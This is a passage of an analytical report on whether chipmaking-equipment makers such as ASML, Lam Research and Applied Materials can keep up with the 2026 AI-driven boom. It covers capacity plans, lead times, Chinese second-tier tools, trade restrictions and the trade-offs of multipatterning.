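As an invented example, suppose expanding would cost a company $100 million (*C*) if the boom faded. A sole supplier's customers will mostly wait, so not expanding might cost it only $50 million (*L*) if the boom lasted. It should expand if it thinks the boom has more than a 67 percent chance of lasting. A competing toolmaker that ships late could lose its place at a process step for years. If that would cost it $300 million, it should expand at any chance above 25 percent. A rival might therefore build on weaker evidence than a monopolist would.

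A toolmaker may also build early to discourage its competitors. The economist Avinash Dixit showed in 1980 how this can work. Once a company has paid for a factory, it will want to keep it busy, so its rivals expect more competition and may build less. The leader then expands sooner, but the industry as a whole doesn't necessarily expand more.

Fear of losing customers gives toolmakers less reason to expand during a boom than this suggests. Fabs rarely switch tools within a process generation, so an etch-tool maker that delivers late may keep its current orders and lose business only when chipmakers choose tools for the next generation. But adding capacity is cheap for process-tool makers. Applied Materials spent $707 million on buildings and equipment in the quarter to July 2026, about 8 percent of its revenue. A year of spending at that rate would equal the gross profit on a little over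 two months of machine sales.

### ASML's reasons to expand

ASML doesn't behave like Cournot's monopolist, who raises the price until nobody is left waiting. Its customers wait more than a year at current prices, so it could sell more scanners without cutting its prices. KSL puts the price of an EUV scanner at $200 million, well below Patel's range. At that price, the 85 scanners planned for 2027 would bring in $17 billion. Without building any more scanners, ASML could add $1.7 billion by raising the price 10 percent, as much revenue as it would get from selling eight or nine more.

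ASML plans to raise both prices and output. It expects price increases to add to its sales in 2027 and 2028, and Hsiao reports that the increases will apply to all its equipment, despite resistance from TSMC. TSMC can't buy EUV scanners elsewhere, but as ASML's largest customer it can bargain over how many it buys and how soon it adopts new models. If this pressure keeps prices below what a shortage would allow, ASML's profit from the boom will depend more on selling more machines.

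Down payments make expansion less risky. Dassen says they are "enough to hurt" a customer that cancels. In the example above, deposits covering half the cost of an idle factory would lower the sole supplier's threshold from 67 to 50 percent. An etch maker with several competitors may find it harder to demand deposits, at least for steps where a customer can choose another machine.

ASML could also lose business in the long run if it expanded too slowly. Chipmakers that couldn't get enough scanners would have more reason to design processes with fewer EUV layers or pay for research into alternatives. When Fouquet promised in April to avoid a bottleneck, he called this "essential to maintaining our current position" (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*). He was speaking to investors, so this is partly reassurance, but a monopolist with a few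 large, well-informed customers does have to consider how they would react to a shortage.

Every toolmaker has reason to fear a slump. ASML's shares traded at more than 45 times expected earnings in June but only about 30 times in October, even as analysts raised their earnings forecasts. Janardan Menon, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told Reuters that the main reason was scepticism about very high expectations for 2028 and 2029. Lam and Applied Materials sell to the same chipmakers, so a slump would hurt them too.

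Chipmakers are cautious about expanding too. Van Gerven quotes Elon Musk's complaint that the fastest rate at which Samsung, TSMC and Micron are comfortable expanding is much slower than he would like. A toolmaker gains nothing by building machines faster than its customers will build fabs, however many competitors it has.

### The shortage of 2021–22

At the peak of the pandemic boom, ASML could meet only about half of demand, according to van Gerven. In a 2022 Financial Times interview reposted on SemiWiki, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, predicted shortages for the next two years and said capacity had to rise by "significantly more than 50 per cent". That is consistent with van Gerven's estimate, since a company meeting half of demand would have to double its capacity to meet all of it.

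In response, ASML announced a large expansion that it could bring into use when needed. Van Gerven reports that the expansion was well under way by April 2026, four years after Wennink's warning. In the meantime, demand for EUV scanners weakened enough that ASML sold at most 45 low-NA machines in 2025. An expansion prompted by one shortage may therefore not be ready until the next one.

Process-tool makers ran short as well. Lam shipped some machines with parts missing and finished them at customers' fabs when the parts arrived. The companies reported that 2022 sales rose by about 14 percent at ASML, 15 percent at Lam and 12 percent at Applied Materials, whose figure is for its financial year. These rates don't show what share of demand Lam or Applied Materials could meet, and ASML's shortfall may well have been worse. But if competition had allowed process-tool makers to expand much faster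 than ASML, their sales should also have grown much faster.

A lack of parts may have stopped them, rather than a lack of will. Lam had a strong incentive to finish its machines, and an etcher delayed by a missing valve is evidence against the second premise rather than the third. The shortage is therefore weak evidence about how fast rivals would choose to expand if they could get everything they needed.

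### How much of the 2026 growth came from extra machines

Lam's year-on-year revenue growth rose from 24 percent in the March quarter of 2026 to 30 percent in the June quarter and 54 percent in the September quarter. Applied Materials' revenue grew by 53 percent in the quarter to October. Revenue also includes services and rises when machines cost more, so these figures don't measure growth in the number of machines.

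Services are the easiest part of revenue to exclude. Wheatley (2026), in *Applied Materials posts impressive 53% jump in revenue as it beats expectations*, reports that Applied Materials' sales of chipmaking machines rose 64 percent, from $4.88 billion to $7.99 billion, while service sales rose 26 percent.

Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026) also reports 64 percent growth in machine sales, but 金融界's *应用材料2026财年第四财季营收104.1亿美元、同比增53%，净利润27.2亿美元* (2026) reports 68 percent, and 17 percent for services. Both pairs of growth rates imply combined sales of about $6.4 billion a year earlier. Applied Materials probably moved some sales from services to machines when it revised its accounts. If so, 64 percent is the fairer comparison.

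Lam's machine sales rose by 53 percent between the March and September quarters, while its customer support revenue rose by about 19 percent. Machines accounted for $5.73 billion of the September quarter's $8.22 billion in revenue, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lam Research beat estimates but shares sold off after Q1 2027 filing* (2026). MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* reports March-quarter revenue of $5.84 billion, including $2.1 billion from customer support, which leaves about $3.74 billion for machines.

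The effect of higher prices is harder to separate. Applied Materials said in August that it was charging more for both new and existing products. Its gross margin on machines, the share of the price left after the cost of making them, rose over the year from 53.5 to 55.4 percent. If the cost of making each machine stayed the same, a price rise of about 4 percent would explain the change. Removing that from the October quarter's growth leaves 57 percent.

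The same method gives a price rise of about 5 percent at Lam between March and September. Adjusting for this would reduce the growth in its machine sales from 53 to 46 percent. The price estimates could be too high, because a busy factory spreads its fixed costs over more machines, which raises margins without any price rise. They could also be too low, because if parts became more expensive, prices would have had to rise further to produce the same margins.

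Customers may also have bought more expensive kinds of machine. If the average Applied Materials machine cost 10 percent more because it was a larger or newer model, the number of machines grew by 43 percent rather than 57 percent. But a newer model may do more work. Applied Materials says its latest epitaxy system for DRAM takes up 20 percent less clean-room space than earlier ones, which helps a fab that has run out of room.

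So even after generous deductions for price and mix, process-tool makers were delivering far more machines by the autumn than a year earlier. Growth over the whole of 2026 was less dramatic:

| Company | What is counted | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Low-NA EUV scanners | At least 44% |
| Applied Materials | Machine sales in dollars | More than 40% |
| Lam Research | All sales in dollars, including services | About 43% |

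The Lam figure is the sum of sales for the first three quarters, including about $6.7 billion for the June quarter, and Lam's forecast for the December quarter. Applied Materials' "calendar 2026" runs to the end of January 2027 and has 53 weeks. Without the extra week and a 4 percent price rise, its growth falls from 40 percent to about 32 percent. ASML's EUV output has therefore probably grown faster than Applied Materials' output of machines. Other toolmakers may be growing even faster in parts of their business, as Tokyo Electron expects to in coater/developers.

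Timing slightly favors process-tool makers in a comparison of 2026 growth. Chipmakers tend to order scanners first because they take longest to arrive. Applied Materials' *Q4 Fiscal 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) described leading-edge logic spending in 2025 as more oriented towards advanced lithography, which the company took as a good sign for process-tool demand in 2026. If so, process tools should have caught up in 2026. Their sales did rise sharply, but ASML's EUV shipments grew at least as fast.

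### From a shortage of clean rooms to a shortage of parts

For much of 2026, chipmakers had no space for more tools. Toolmakers' growth in that period is a poor measure of how fast they could expand, because even an etch maker with spare capacity can't deliver tools to an unfinished building.

An Investing.com *Earnings call transcript* from October 2025 already listed clean-room space among the possible limits on Lam's growth. In February 2026, Applied Materials expected its machine sales to grow by more than 20 percent that year, mostly in the second half because clean-room space was short, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Applied Materials, Inc. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. By November it expected growth of more than 40 percent.

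Lam also raised its estimate of total 2026 WFE spending to $140 billion in April, while warning of what MarketBeat calls near-term execution constraints. By July the estimate was in the low $150 billions, and Lam said customers were securing orders for tools to fill the clean rooms they were building (StatementDog, *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). In August Applied Materials said customers had found new ways around the lack of space and had significantly increased their demand for deliveries.

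After that, supply became a larger concern. In September Lam's finance chief described chip demand as "fundamentally sold out" and capacity as the constraint (Holloway, 2026, *Lam Research says chip demand 'fundamentally sold out'*). This could mean chipmakers' capacity or toolmakers'. But EconoTimes reports that on the October call Lam named shortages of some components alongside clean-room space. Quartr's *Lam Research (LRCX) Q4 2026 earnings summary* also refers to near-term supply constraints in its headline for that quarter.

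The companies' sales forecasts fit this account. Lam expects revenue of about $8.6 billion in the December quarter, only 5 percent more than in the September quarter, after an increase of more than 20 percent the quarter before. Applied Materials forecasts $10.6 billion to $11.6 billion for the quarter to January. The middle of that range is nearly 7 percent above the previous quarter, but the January quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so weekly sales would fall by about 1 percent.

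This slowdown may not happen, since both companies slightly beat their last forecasts. A shortage of clean-room space could also explain it as well as a shortage of parts. Still, these are the first signs in this boom that process-tool makers may be reaching their own limits. At the start of the year, they could attribute constraints entirely to their customers' buildings.

To speed up its supply of parts, Lam has opened its largest American warehouse, in Silicon Valley, where automated equipment stores and retrieves them (*Lam's New Logistics Hub*, from Lam Research). A warehouse can prevent delays in getting parts that Lam already has, but not shortages of parts that suppliers haven't made.

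### Longer waits for process tools

In August 2026 TrendForce, citing the Korean newspaper ETNews, reported that lead times for key equipment from the five largest toolmakers had grown to 1.5 to 2 times their earlier length. Ijiwei put the wait for ordinary etch and deposition tools at 12 months, double what it had been. Customers wait only a little longer for an EUV scanner.

A doubled lead time can mean that orders have grown much faster than output. Suppose an etch maker's backlog grew from six months to twelve over a year, even though its monthly shipments rose 50 percent. Its order book would be three times as large. If shipments rose steadily, monthly orders must have averaged about 2.25 times its initial monthly shipments. Its rivals may have expanded quickly too, but none of them could have kept up with orders like that.

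The wait can also lengthen without a shortage. If a chipmaker knows that its clean room will open in August 2027, it may order its etchers in August 2026 to be safe. The toolmaker could deliver them in six months, but the chipmaker doesn't want them until the clean room opens. Early ordering probably explains some of the increase, since Samsung and SK Hynix were considering it.

Lead times also differ widely between makers. Envalith's figures show Tokyo Electron's lead times falling to three or four months across its products. That is hard to reconcile with longer lead times at all five companies, unless the increase affected only certain machines or began later. At a Korean supplier of TSMC and Micron, the wait for some equipment grew from three or four months to between six and eight. Piotech could deliver its deposition tools in about ten months, only two months sooner than the global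 norm that ijiwei reports. The queues at these smaller makers indicate that chipmakers do not find etchers and deposition tools easy to get.

### Plans for 2027 and 2028

Applied Materials has the clearest expansion plan of any large process-tool maker. It nearly doubled its manufacturing space worldwide over several years, then opened a manufacturing centre in Singapore in the summer of 2026. It is now hiring and training enough people to be able to double its quarterly output of machines from its mid-2026 level by 2028. In one quarter it added more than 1,500 people in manufacturing and customer support.

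ASML's plan is about as ambitious as Applied Materials' plan for a 100 percent increase, if we count wafers instead of machines. ASML's 2027 scanners should add 45 percent more wafer capacity than its 2026 scanners. Raising output from 85 machines to 110 in 2028, with no further gain in speed, would bring the increase to 88 percent over two years. Building the extra dozen machines ASML is considering would bring it to 108 percent.

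Applied Materials, the largest process-tool maker, isn't planning to expand much faster than ASML, if at all. But it may find it easier to speed up, because it already has most of the factory space it needs and mainly has to fill it with trained people, while ASML has to make more machines in the same clean rooms.

Forecasts of total spending also suggest that process-tool makers will have little spare capacity. Lam expects spending on wafer fabrication equipment to rise from about $155 billion in 2026 to more than $200 billion in 2027, an increase of at least 29 percent, with DRAM growing fastest. If scanners make up a quarter of 2026 spending and rise by 40 percent, because ASML ships more of them at higher prices, spending on everything else would need to rise by only 25 percent to reach $200 billion.

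Leading-edge fabs should get a larger than average share of this increase. Applied Materials expects leading-edge logic, DRAM and advanced packaging, which joins chips together, to account for about 80 percent of the growth in 2026 and 2027. That would be $36 billion of a $45 billion increase. Assuming those areas made up 60 percent of spending in 2026, spending on them would grow by about 39 percent. After allowing 4 percent for price rises, the growth would be 33 percent, still below the 45 percent increase in the wafer capacity of ASML's new EUV scanners.

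These forecasts partly reflect what toolmakers think they can ship, and the total could end up well above $200 billion. Lam raised its 2026 estimate three times in seven months. But the toolmakers' own plans give chipmakers no reason to expect that competition will produce a surplus of etchers in 2027.

How much both kinds of maker can produce after 2028 depends on decisions they are making now. ASML is already building its Eindhoven campus. Applied Materials is planning another expansion that would let it raise output further by 2030, but it describes this expansion as an option, so it can still wait to see whether the boom lasts.

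## What a less productive tool from a second-tier maker is worth

A fab that can't get enough etchers from Lam or Tokyo Electron may be able to buy some from a second-tier maker, whose machines do the same step but are less proven or less productive at the leading edge. The most prominent second-tier makers are Chinese companies such as AMEC, Naura and Piotech. The claim's fourth premise is that extra tools do as much work as existing ones. If second-tier tools do less, how much the fab loses depends on whether they run slowly, break down or spoil wafers.

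### Effective capacity

A tool's effective capacity, *E*, is the number of wafers an hour that it processes and leaves usable:

$$E = r\,u\,y$$

Here *r* and *u* are the tool's speed and availability, as in the earlier capacity formula, and *y* is the share of wafers it leaves usable. Ruining 1 percent of the chips on every wafer lowers *y* as much as ruining one wafer in a hundred.

Two tools with the same effective capacity can have different effects on a fab. If an etcher is 10 percent slower than the leader's, the fab needs 11 percent more etchers. If it is as fast as the leader's but spoils a tenth of its wafers, the fab has to start 11 percent more wafers, and the extra wafers take up time on other tools too. The table shows what the example fab from earlier would need to finish 50,000 good wafers a month with different etchers.

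| Etchers in the fab | Etchers needed | EUV passes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 wafers an hour, available 90% of the time, no losses | 191 | 1,370 |
| Same, but 30% slower | 272 | 1,370 |
| Same, but available 80% of the time | 215 | 1,370 |
| Same, but spoil 0.5% of wafers at each of 20 steps | 211 | 1,514 |

If second-tier etchers run at 70 percent of the speed of the leader's, the fab needs 1.43 times as many machines (1 ÷ 0.7). The 81 extra etchers take up floor space and, at two power supplies each, need 162 more power supplies. If power supplies are scarce, each one adds 30 percent less etching capacity in a slow etcher than in a fast one.

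Breakdowns do more harm than the lost hours alone, because wafers pile up while a machine is down. In Kalir and Rozen's example, a wafer takes 17 weeks when the bottleneck runs at 90 percent of capacity. If unreliable etchers became the bottleneck and doubled the variability, a wafer would take 25 weeks. To get back to 17 weeks, the fab would have to buy 10 percent more etchers and run them at 82 percent of capacity.

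Of these faults, only spoiled wafers use up scanner time. Losing 0.5 percent at each of 20 steps leaves 90.5 percent of wafers good (0.995²⁰), so the fab has to start 10.5 percent more to finish the same number. Every other tool, including the EUV scanners, then has to make about 10.5 percent more passes. If all leading-edge fabs lost wafers at this rate, the 110 scanners ASML may ship in 2028 would produce only as many good wafers as about 100 scanners would without the losses.

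The 10.5 percent figure is for a fab that discovers the faults only when it tests the finished chips. If the fab caught each spoiled wafer immediately, and the 20 steps were spread evenly through the process, the average tool would make only about 5 percent more passes. Early detection might help less with scanners, because fabs use EUV mostly for the transistors and the lowest wiring levels. A wafer that fails halfway up the wiring has already used nearly all its EUV time.

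### When a fab gains from tools that spoil wafers

An etcher that spoils some wafers can still be worth having if the fab is short of etchers. Suppose a fab has enough scanners for 50,000 wafers a month but enough leading etchers for only 40,000, and each wafer needs 100 etch steps. If second-tier etchers take over 20 of those steps, the leading etchers can handle the other 80 for all 50,000 wafers. If the second-tier etchers spoil 0.5 percent of wafers at each of their steps, the fab finishes about 45,200 good wafers a month, 13 percent more than with the leading etchers alone. The spoiled wafers use scanner time, but the scanners would otherwise have been idle for that time.

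In this example, the fab breaks even if it loses about 1 percent of its wafers at each step that second-tier etchers take over, because each of those steps relieves the leading etchers of 1 percent of their work.

If scanners already limit a fab's output, every spoiled wafer reduces that output, and buying more etchers can't make up for it. Slow etchers can relieve a shortage of process tools whenever the fab has room for them, but etchers that spoil wafers help only if the scanners have spare time. ASML expects demand for EUV scanners to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, so a fab may not have spare scanner time for long.

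### Using weaker tools for easier steps

A fab can reduce its losses by giving the weaker etchers the easiest steps. A wide trench in an upper wiring level, for example, leaves more room for error than the gap between two transistor sheets. If second-tier etchers spoiled 0.1 percent of wafers instead of 0.5 percent at each of the 20 easiest steps, the fab would finish 49,000 good wafers a month. If they ran at 70 percent of the speed of the leading machines, the fab would need 55 of them to do the work of 38 leading ones.

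Using second-tier tools for the easy steps is simplest in a new fab, which can order leading tools only for the critical steps. An existing fab would have to move its leading etchers from easy steps to hard ones, and some of those etchers would need different chambers or couldn't do the new work at all. Engineers would have to approve both the second-tier machine at the easy step and the leading machine at its new one.

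Chinese fabs have generally introduced local tools for the easier steps first. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking tools* (2026) reports that Chinese makers supply more than 80 percent of the tools for stripping resist and 50 to 60 percent of etchers for older processes, but 20 to 30 percent of tools for thin-film deposition and below 5 percent for lithography. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing a Reuters source, puts self-sufficiency in resist removal and cleaning at only about 50 percent, though both accounts describe Chinese makers as doing well in these easier steps.

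World market shares follow a similar pattern. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts Chinese toolmakers' share in 2025 at 12.6 percent for polishing machines, 10.2 percent for etching and cleaning, 9.8 percent for deposition and 0.2 percent for lithography. An earlier CSET analysis describes polishing machines as less complex equipment.

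Chinese tools are less useful for checking wafers. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eliminates Chinese Equipment Use in 2nm Production* (2025) says that Chinese makers remain well behind in advanced metrology and inspection, and that they supply less than a tenth of some kinds of equipment used in Chinese fabs. A fab that can't get enough inspection tools from KLA is therefore unlikely to find a Chinese substitute.

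Weaker tools can also free leading ones for other countries. China bought about 36.5 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to TrendForce, and local makers met about 23 percent of that demand. If they had met 33 percent, foreign toolmakers could have sold more equipment elsewhere, worth almost 6 percent of what the rest of the world bought. Much of it would have been designed for older processes, but the toolmakers could have used some of the factory space, staff and parts to build leading-edge tools instead.

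### Faster delivery, and what it is worth

In August 2026 AMEC was quoting delivery times of about nine months for its etchers and Piotech about ten for its deposition tools, while makers outside China took about twelve for both kinds of tool. For a chipmaker in a hurry, a machine that arrives sooner can be worth more even if it processes wafers more slowly.

Suppose a fab orders one etcher from AMEC and one from a leading maker on the same day, and the AMEC machine works at 70 percent of the leader's speed (an invented figure). If each starts work on delivery, the AMEC machine, which arrives sooner, will be ahead in total wafers processed until the nineteenth month after the order. In practice, a fab short of etchers would want both machines.

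This works only if the fab has already approved the AMEC machine. According to Tom's Hardware, approving a new etch or deposition tool for a leading-edge production line normally takes 18 to 24 months after installation. With nine months for delivery, the total is more than two years, so saving three months on delivery would hardly matter.

Chinese makers may also struggle to keep their delivery times short. Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, reports record orders but warns that late components could delay deliveries. 김 (2026), in the Korean newspaper article *신규도 중고도 없다”…中 반도체 장비업계, 공급난이 기회* (ETNews), says that suppliers are giving AI data centres priority for some of the chips used in chipmaking tools.

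Second-hand tools used to be another way for Chinese fabs to get machines quickly. They come from leading makers, so engineers already know how well they work. But 김 reports that Samsung and SK Hynix now keep more of the machines they would once have sold and use them for older processes or advanced packaging.

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market was 23 percent by value in 2025. By number of tools it was 35 percent, up from 25 percent a year earlier, according to 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, also in ETNews. 이 describes the 35 percent as a share of all tools already in Chinese fabs, but that is hard to believe, because fabs would have had to expand their installed base by at least 15 percent in one year, buying only Chinese machines, to raise the share by ten points. The figure more likely covers tools installed during 2025.

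If so, the average Chinese tool cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one. Part of the gap comes from scanners, which are expensive and nearly all foreign, and from Chinese makers' focus on simpler machines. Price competition is probably another reason. Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026) quotes an industry official who says that dozens of Chinese companies make tools for every process, with little difference between their products.

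### How the tools perform in production

Public measurements of second-tier tools in working fabs are scarce. Piotech's deposition tools have averaged more than 90 percent availability in customers' fabs, about the same as foreign tools, though this figure probably comes from the company itself. Availability doesn't account for speed or the share of wafers the tools spoil, so it isn't enough to calculate their effective capacity.

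Several Chinese industry insiders cited by Tom's Hardware said in May 2026 that it would take three to five years to find out whether local tools could meet the yield, throughput and uptime demands of volume production. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) reports that Chinese toolmakers have early machines capable of 7-nanometre work but get too little feedback from fabs to prove that their tools give good yields in advanced processes.

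Richard Chang, who founded SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, wants fabs to provide that feedback by running trials on their production lines. He suggests starting with batches of up to 100 wafers to limit the damage. But if 0.5 percent of wafers were being lost, a 100-wafer trial would have a 61 percent chance of losing none, and the fab would need about 600 wafers to have a 95 percent chance of losing at least one. Engineers can learn more from each wafer by counting particles and faulty chips, but they still need a long trial to find small losses.

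Naura's etchers are in use at 14 nanometres, and SMIC is testing them on a 7-nanometre line, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah. One of Reuters' sources said Naura had improved faster because the government required fabs to use at least 50 percent Chinese equipment. The quota also makes adoption weaker evidence of quality, because a fab might buy a Chinese etcher to meet it even if a foreign one would spoil fewer wafers.

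Chinese fabs are also limited in what they can make without foreign tools. Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that the memory maker YMTC wants 70 percent of its tools to be Chinese, but its advanced flash memory still depends on foreign machines.

AMEC has better evidence from outside China. The company says TSMC's suppliers use its etching technology at several generations down to 3 nanometres. TSMC hasn't confirmed how widely it uses AMEC's machines, but Taiwan News, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that TSMC has used etchers from AMEC and from Mattson, an American company until a Chinese group bought it in 2016. TSMC could have bought all its etchers from Lam, Tokyo Electron or Applied Materials, so it must have found the AMEC and Mattson machines good enough for at least some steps.

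Korean chipmakers also use local tools in large-scale production. According to 이, Korean machines make up about 20 percent of the tools in Korean fabs, and that share has barely changed. Samsung and SK Hynix can buy freely from American and Japanese makers, so they have less reason than Chinese fabs to use local tools for more steps. We can't infer from the steady share whether Korean tools are slower or less reliable, or how much more of the work they could do in a shortage.

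Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* reports that maintenance problems and faults in newly installed tools reduced SMIC's yields for more than a month in early 2025. Prices were stable, but SMIC's revenue fell short because it had fewer good wafers to sell. The new tools weren't necessarily Chinese. American rules stop American toolmakers from servicing their advanced machines in China, which could have made the problems harder to fix.

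### Where trade rules matter more than performance

TSMC decided not to use Chinese tools on its 2-nanometre lines because it expected American restrictions, according to Taiwan News. A proposed law, the Chip EQUIP Act, would stop companies that receive American subsidies or tax credits from buying Chinese chipmaking tools. TSMC is building fabs in Arizona and didn't want to risk losing that support.

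TSMC had also considered removing Chinese tools from its 3-nanometre lines about a year earlier. But that process was already in production, and replacing approved machines would have been slow and could have hurt yields. So TSMC made the change at 2 nanometres, where production was just starting. These reports don't mention poor performance as a reason. If the Chinese tools at 3 nanometres had been spoiling many wafers, TSMC would have had less reason to worry that replacing them would hurt yields.

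Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly cuts Chinese chipmaking tools from 2nm fabs* says TSMC approved only Japanese, American and European tools for the new lines. Even if AMEC had hundreds of suitable etchers ready to ship, they wouldn't relieve a shortage on those lines. Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel have also won American subsidies, so the same law could discourage them from buying Chinese tools.

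In China, trade rules have made weaker tools more valuable. Tom's Hardware reports that some of SMIC's foreign machines stand idle because the company can't get spare parts or service for them. Replacing an idle foreign etcher with a Chinese one would add capacity even if the new machine were only 70 percent as fast as the old one had been.

American restrictions may soon tighten further. On 4 December 2026 the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية, in *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add the MATCH Act to a defence bill. The Act would limit ASML's sales to China. According to Tom's Hardware, the version introduced in April would ban selling immersion DUV scanners to major Chinese chipmakers and servicing the ones they already have. If that version became law, Chinese fabs would need local scanners much more urgently,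 while ASML could sell more immersion scanners to chipmakers elsewhere.

### No second-tier EUV scanner

A chipmaker short of EUV scanners can't buy a slower one from another company. China has an EUV prototype, but Tom's Hardware reports that it hasn't yet made any chips. In the earlier example, customers want 130 scanners in 2028 and ASML can ship only 110. If a rival sold EUV scanners that were just as accurate but 70 percent as fast, 29 of them would fill the 20-scanner gap. An etch maker with the same shortfall may well have such a rival.

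A second-tier maker of DUV scanners is emerging in China, in addition to Nikon and Canon. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), citing The Information, reports that SMIC, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT were due to receive the first Chinese immersion scanners in 2026. These can print features for 28-nanometre chips in a single exposure. Tom's Hardware puts Chinese production at about five a year, compared with ASML's 130. It also reports that an immersion scanner under test at SMIC resembles a model ASML introduced in 2008.

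The closest substitute for an EUV scanner is multipatterning, in which a fab splits one dense pattern into several coarser ones and prints them separately with DUV. Chinese fabs can reach 7 nanometres this way. Suppose a 3-nanometre process could replace 5 of its 20 EUV exposures with three immersion DUV exposures each. It would need a quarter less EUV time, but its DUV exposures would rise from about 50 to 65.

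Engineers would first have to redesign the process for multipatterning, and each extra exposure could misalign a layer. The extra exposures would also need about ten more rounds of etching, and more deposition and measurement. Multipatterning could therefore ease a shortage of EUV scanners only if the fab had both DUV scanners and process tools to spare.

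## Which equipment would run short first under different kinds of demand

Fabs need different mixes of tools to make processors, working memory and storage. If AI companies mainly wanted more processors, scanners might run short first, while a boom in memory demand would put more strain on the supply of etchers and deposition tools. Which equipment runs short first also depends on how fast demand grows and whether chipmakers can work around a shortage.

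### Logic, DRAM and flash memory

Advanced logic relies on EUV the most. A 3-nanometre wafer needs about 20 EUV passes, compared with roughly five for DRAM by the earlier estimate. By Patel's figures, EUV accounts for about 28 percent of the cost of a finished 3-nanometre wafer, compared with a share in the teens for DRAM.

3D NAND flash memory needs no EUV. Its makers fit more data on a chip by stacking memory cells, now in more than 200 layers, instead of printing them smaller. The fab deposits these layers as films, one after another, with no exposure in between. An etcher then cuts narrow holes down through them. Such deep holes take a long time to etch, so each machine handles few wafers an hour.

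Reliable public counts of etch steps are hard to find for any of these chips. The table below therefore uses the earlier assumption of 100 steps for logic and two different guesses for DRAM. The assumed throughputs are 150 wafers an hour for each scanner and 40 for each etcher.

| Wafer | EUV passes | Etch steps (assumed) | Etchers needed per EUV scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre logic | 20 | 100 | 19 |
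| DRAM, low guess | 5 | 50 | 38 |
| DRAM, high guess | 5 | 100 | 75 |

Even on the low guess, a memory maker needs twice as many etchers per EUV scanner as a logic maker. At that ratio, DRAM would take about 40% of the EUV passes needed to make a gigawatt of accelerators, but nearly 60% of the etching.

Lam expects equipment spending to grow fastest in DRAM in 2027, EconoTimes reports. A boom led by memory could leave fabs short of process tools even if ASML delivered every scanner it had promised. The difference between DRAM and logic in etchers needed per scanner will shrink as memory makers use more EUV. With eight EUV passes and 50 etch steps per wafer, DRAM would need about 23 etchers per scanner, not much more than logic.

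Stacking DRAM cells vertically, as memory makers already do with flash, could later reverse that trend. They hope to do this by the end of the decade or early in the next. Patel expects them to keep using EUV for this 3D DRAM but to get far more bits from each exposure. Fabs would need a very different set of deposition tools and etchers, while their lithography tools would change least. If 3D DRAM arrived during a boom, it would reduce demand for EUV scanners just as orders for process tools jumped.

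A surge in demand for storage alone would need no EUV scanners. Deep-hole etchers would probably run short, since Tokyo Electron is only starting to sell them and fabs can't use ordinary etchers instead. But phones and PCs take a larger share of the world's flash than of its DRAM, according to Patel, so falling phone sales free up relatively more flash for data centres. Flash makers could therefore meet some of the new demand without buying tools.

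They couldn't easily lend their machines to DRAM makers, though. Logic, DRAM and flash fabs use such different mixes of tools that Patel rules out quickly converting one kind to another.

### Replacing one EUV exposure with several DUV exposures

Multipatterning lets a fab make fine patterns without EUV, but it adds work for process tools. In a single exposure, an immersion DUV scanner can't print lines closer together than about 80 nanometres, measured from centre to centre. A fab that wants lines 40 nanometres apart can print them in two halves:

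1. It deposits a hard mask, a film that stands up to etching better than photoresist does.
2. It coats the wafer with resist, prints every second line and etches those lines into the hard mask.
3. It strips the resist, coats the wafer again, prints the missing lines in the gaps and etches those too.
4. It etches the complete pattern through the hard mask into the film below.

An EUV scanner could print all the lines in step 2, so the fab could skip step 3. With DUV, for each additional exposure the fab repeats step 3, including the coating, etching, cleaning and measuring.

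Another method uses deposition to multiply the lines. The fab prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin, even film and removes the lines. Two thin walls of film remain where each line stood, so the pattern is twice as dense. The fab still needs at least one more exposure to cut the walls to the right lengths. This method uses fewer exposures but more deposition and etching. The film has to be so even that fabs often use atomic layer deposition, a type of deposition with fewer equipment suppliers.

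In the earlier example, a 3-nanometre process replaced 5 of its 20 EUV exposures with three DUV exposures each. The same EUV scanners could then print a third more wafers. To make that many wafers, the fab would need 47 percent more etching capacity, because each wafer would need 110 etch steps instead of 100. It would also need 73 percent more DUV capacity, as DUV exposures per wafer would rise from 50 to 65.

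A fab with 10 percent spare etching capacity could replace only one EUV exposure with multipatterning before it needed more etchers. It could then make 5 percent more wafers, with 7 percent more etching and 12 percent more DUV exposures. Its DUV scanners probably wouldn't have enough spare time for this, since fabs tend to keep lithography busy. Most of the extra immersion scanners would have to come from ASML, so multipatterning only partly frees chipmakers from depending on ASML.

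Multipatterning looks more useful in new fabs, which can order the right mix of tools from the start. Suppose again that customers want 130 EUV scanners in 2028 and ASML can ship 110. If the new fabs replaced 3 of their 20 EUV exposures with multipatterning, they would need only about 110 scanners. But each wafer would need 6 percent more etching. If the ratio of required to available etchers had been 1.10, it would rise to 1.17, and etchers would become the limit.

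Changing the process would also take time. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, says in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new generation such as 1.4 nanometres, building the capacity and reaching high volume takes five to seven years. Altering a few layers of an existing process is a much smaller job, but the fab would still have to prove that the new steps didn't spoil chips, and its customers would need new masks and perhaps new designs. Multipatterning would therefore help more in a boom that chipmakers saw coming than in a sudden one.

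### Moving capacity from phones and older processes

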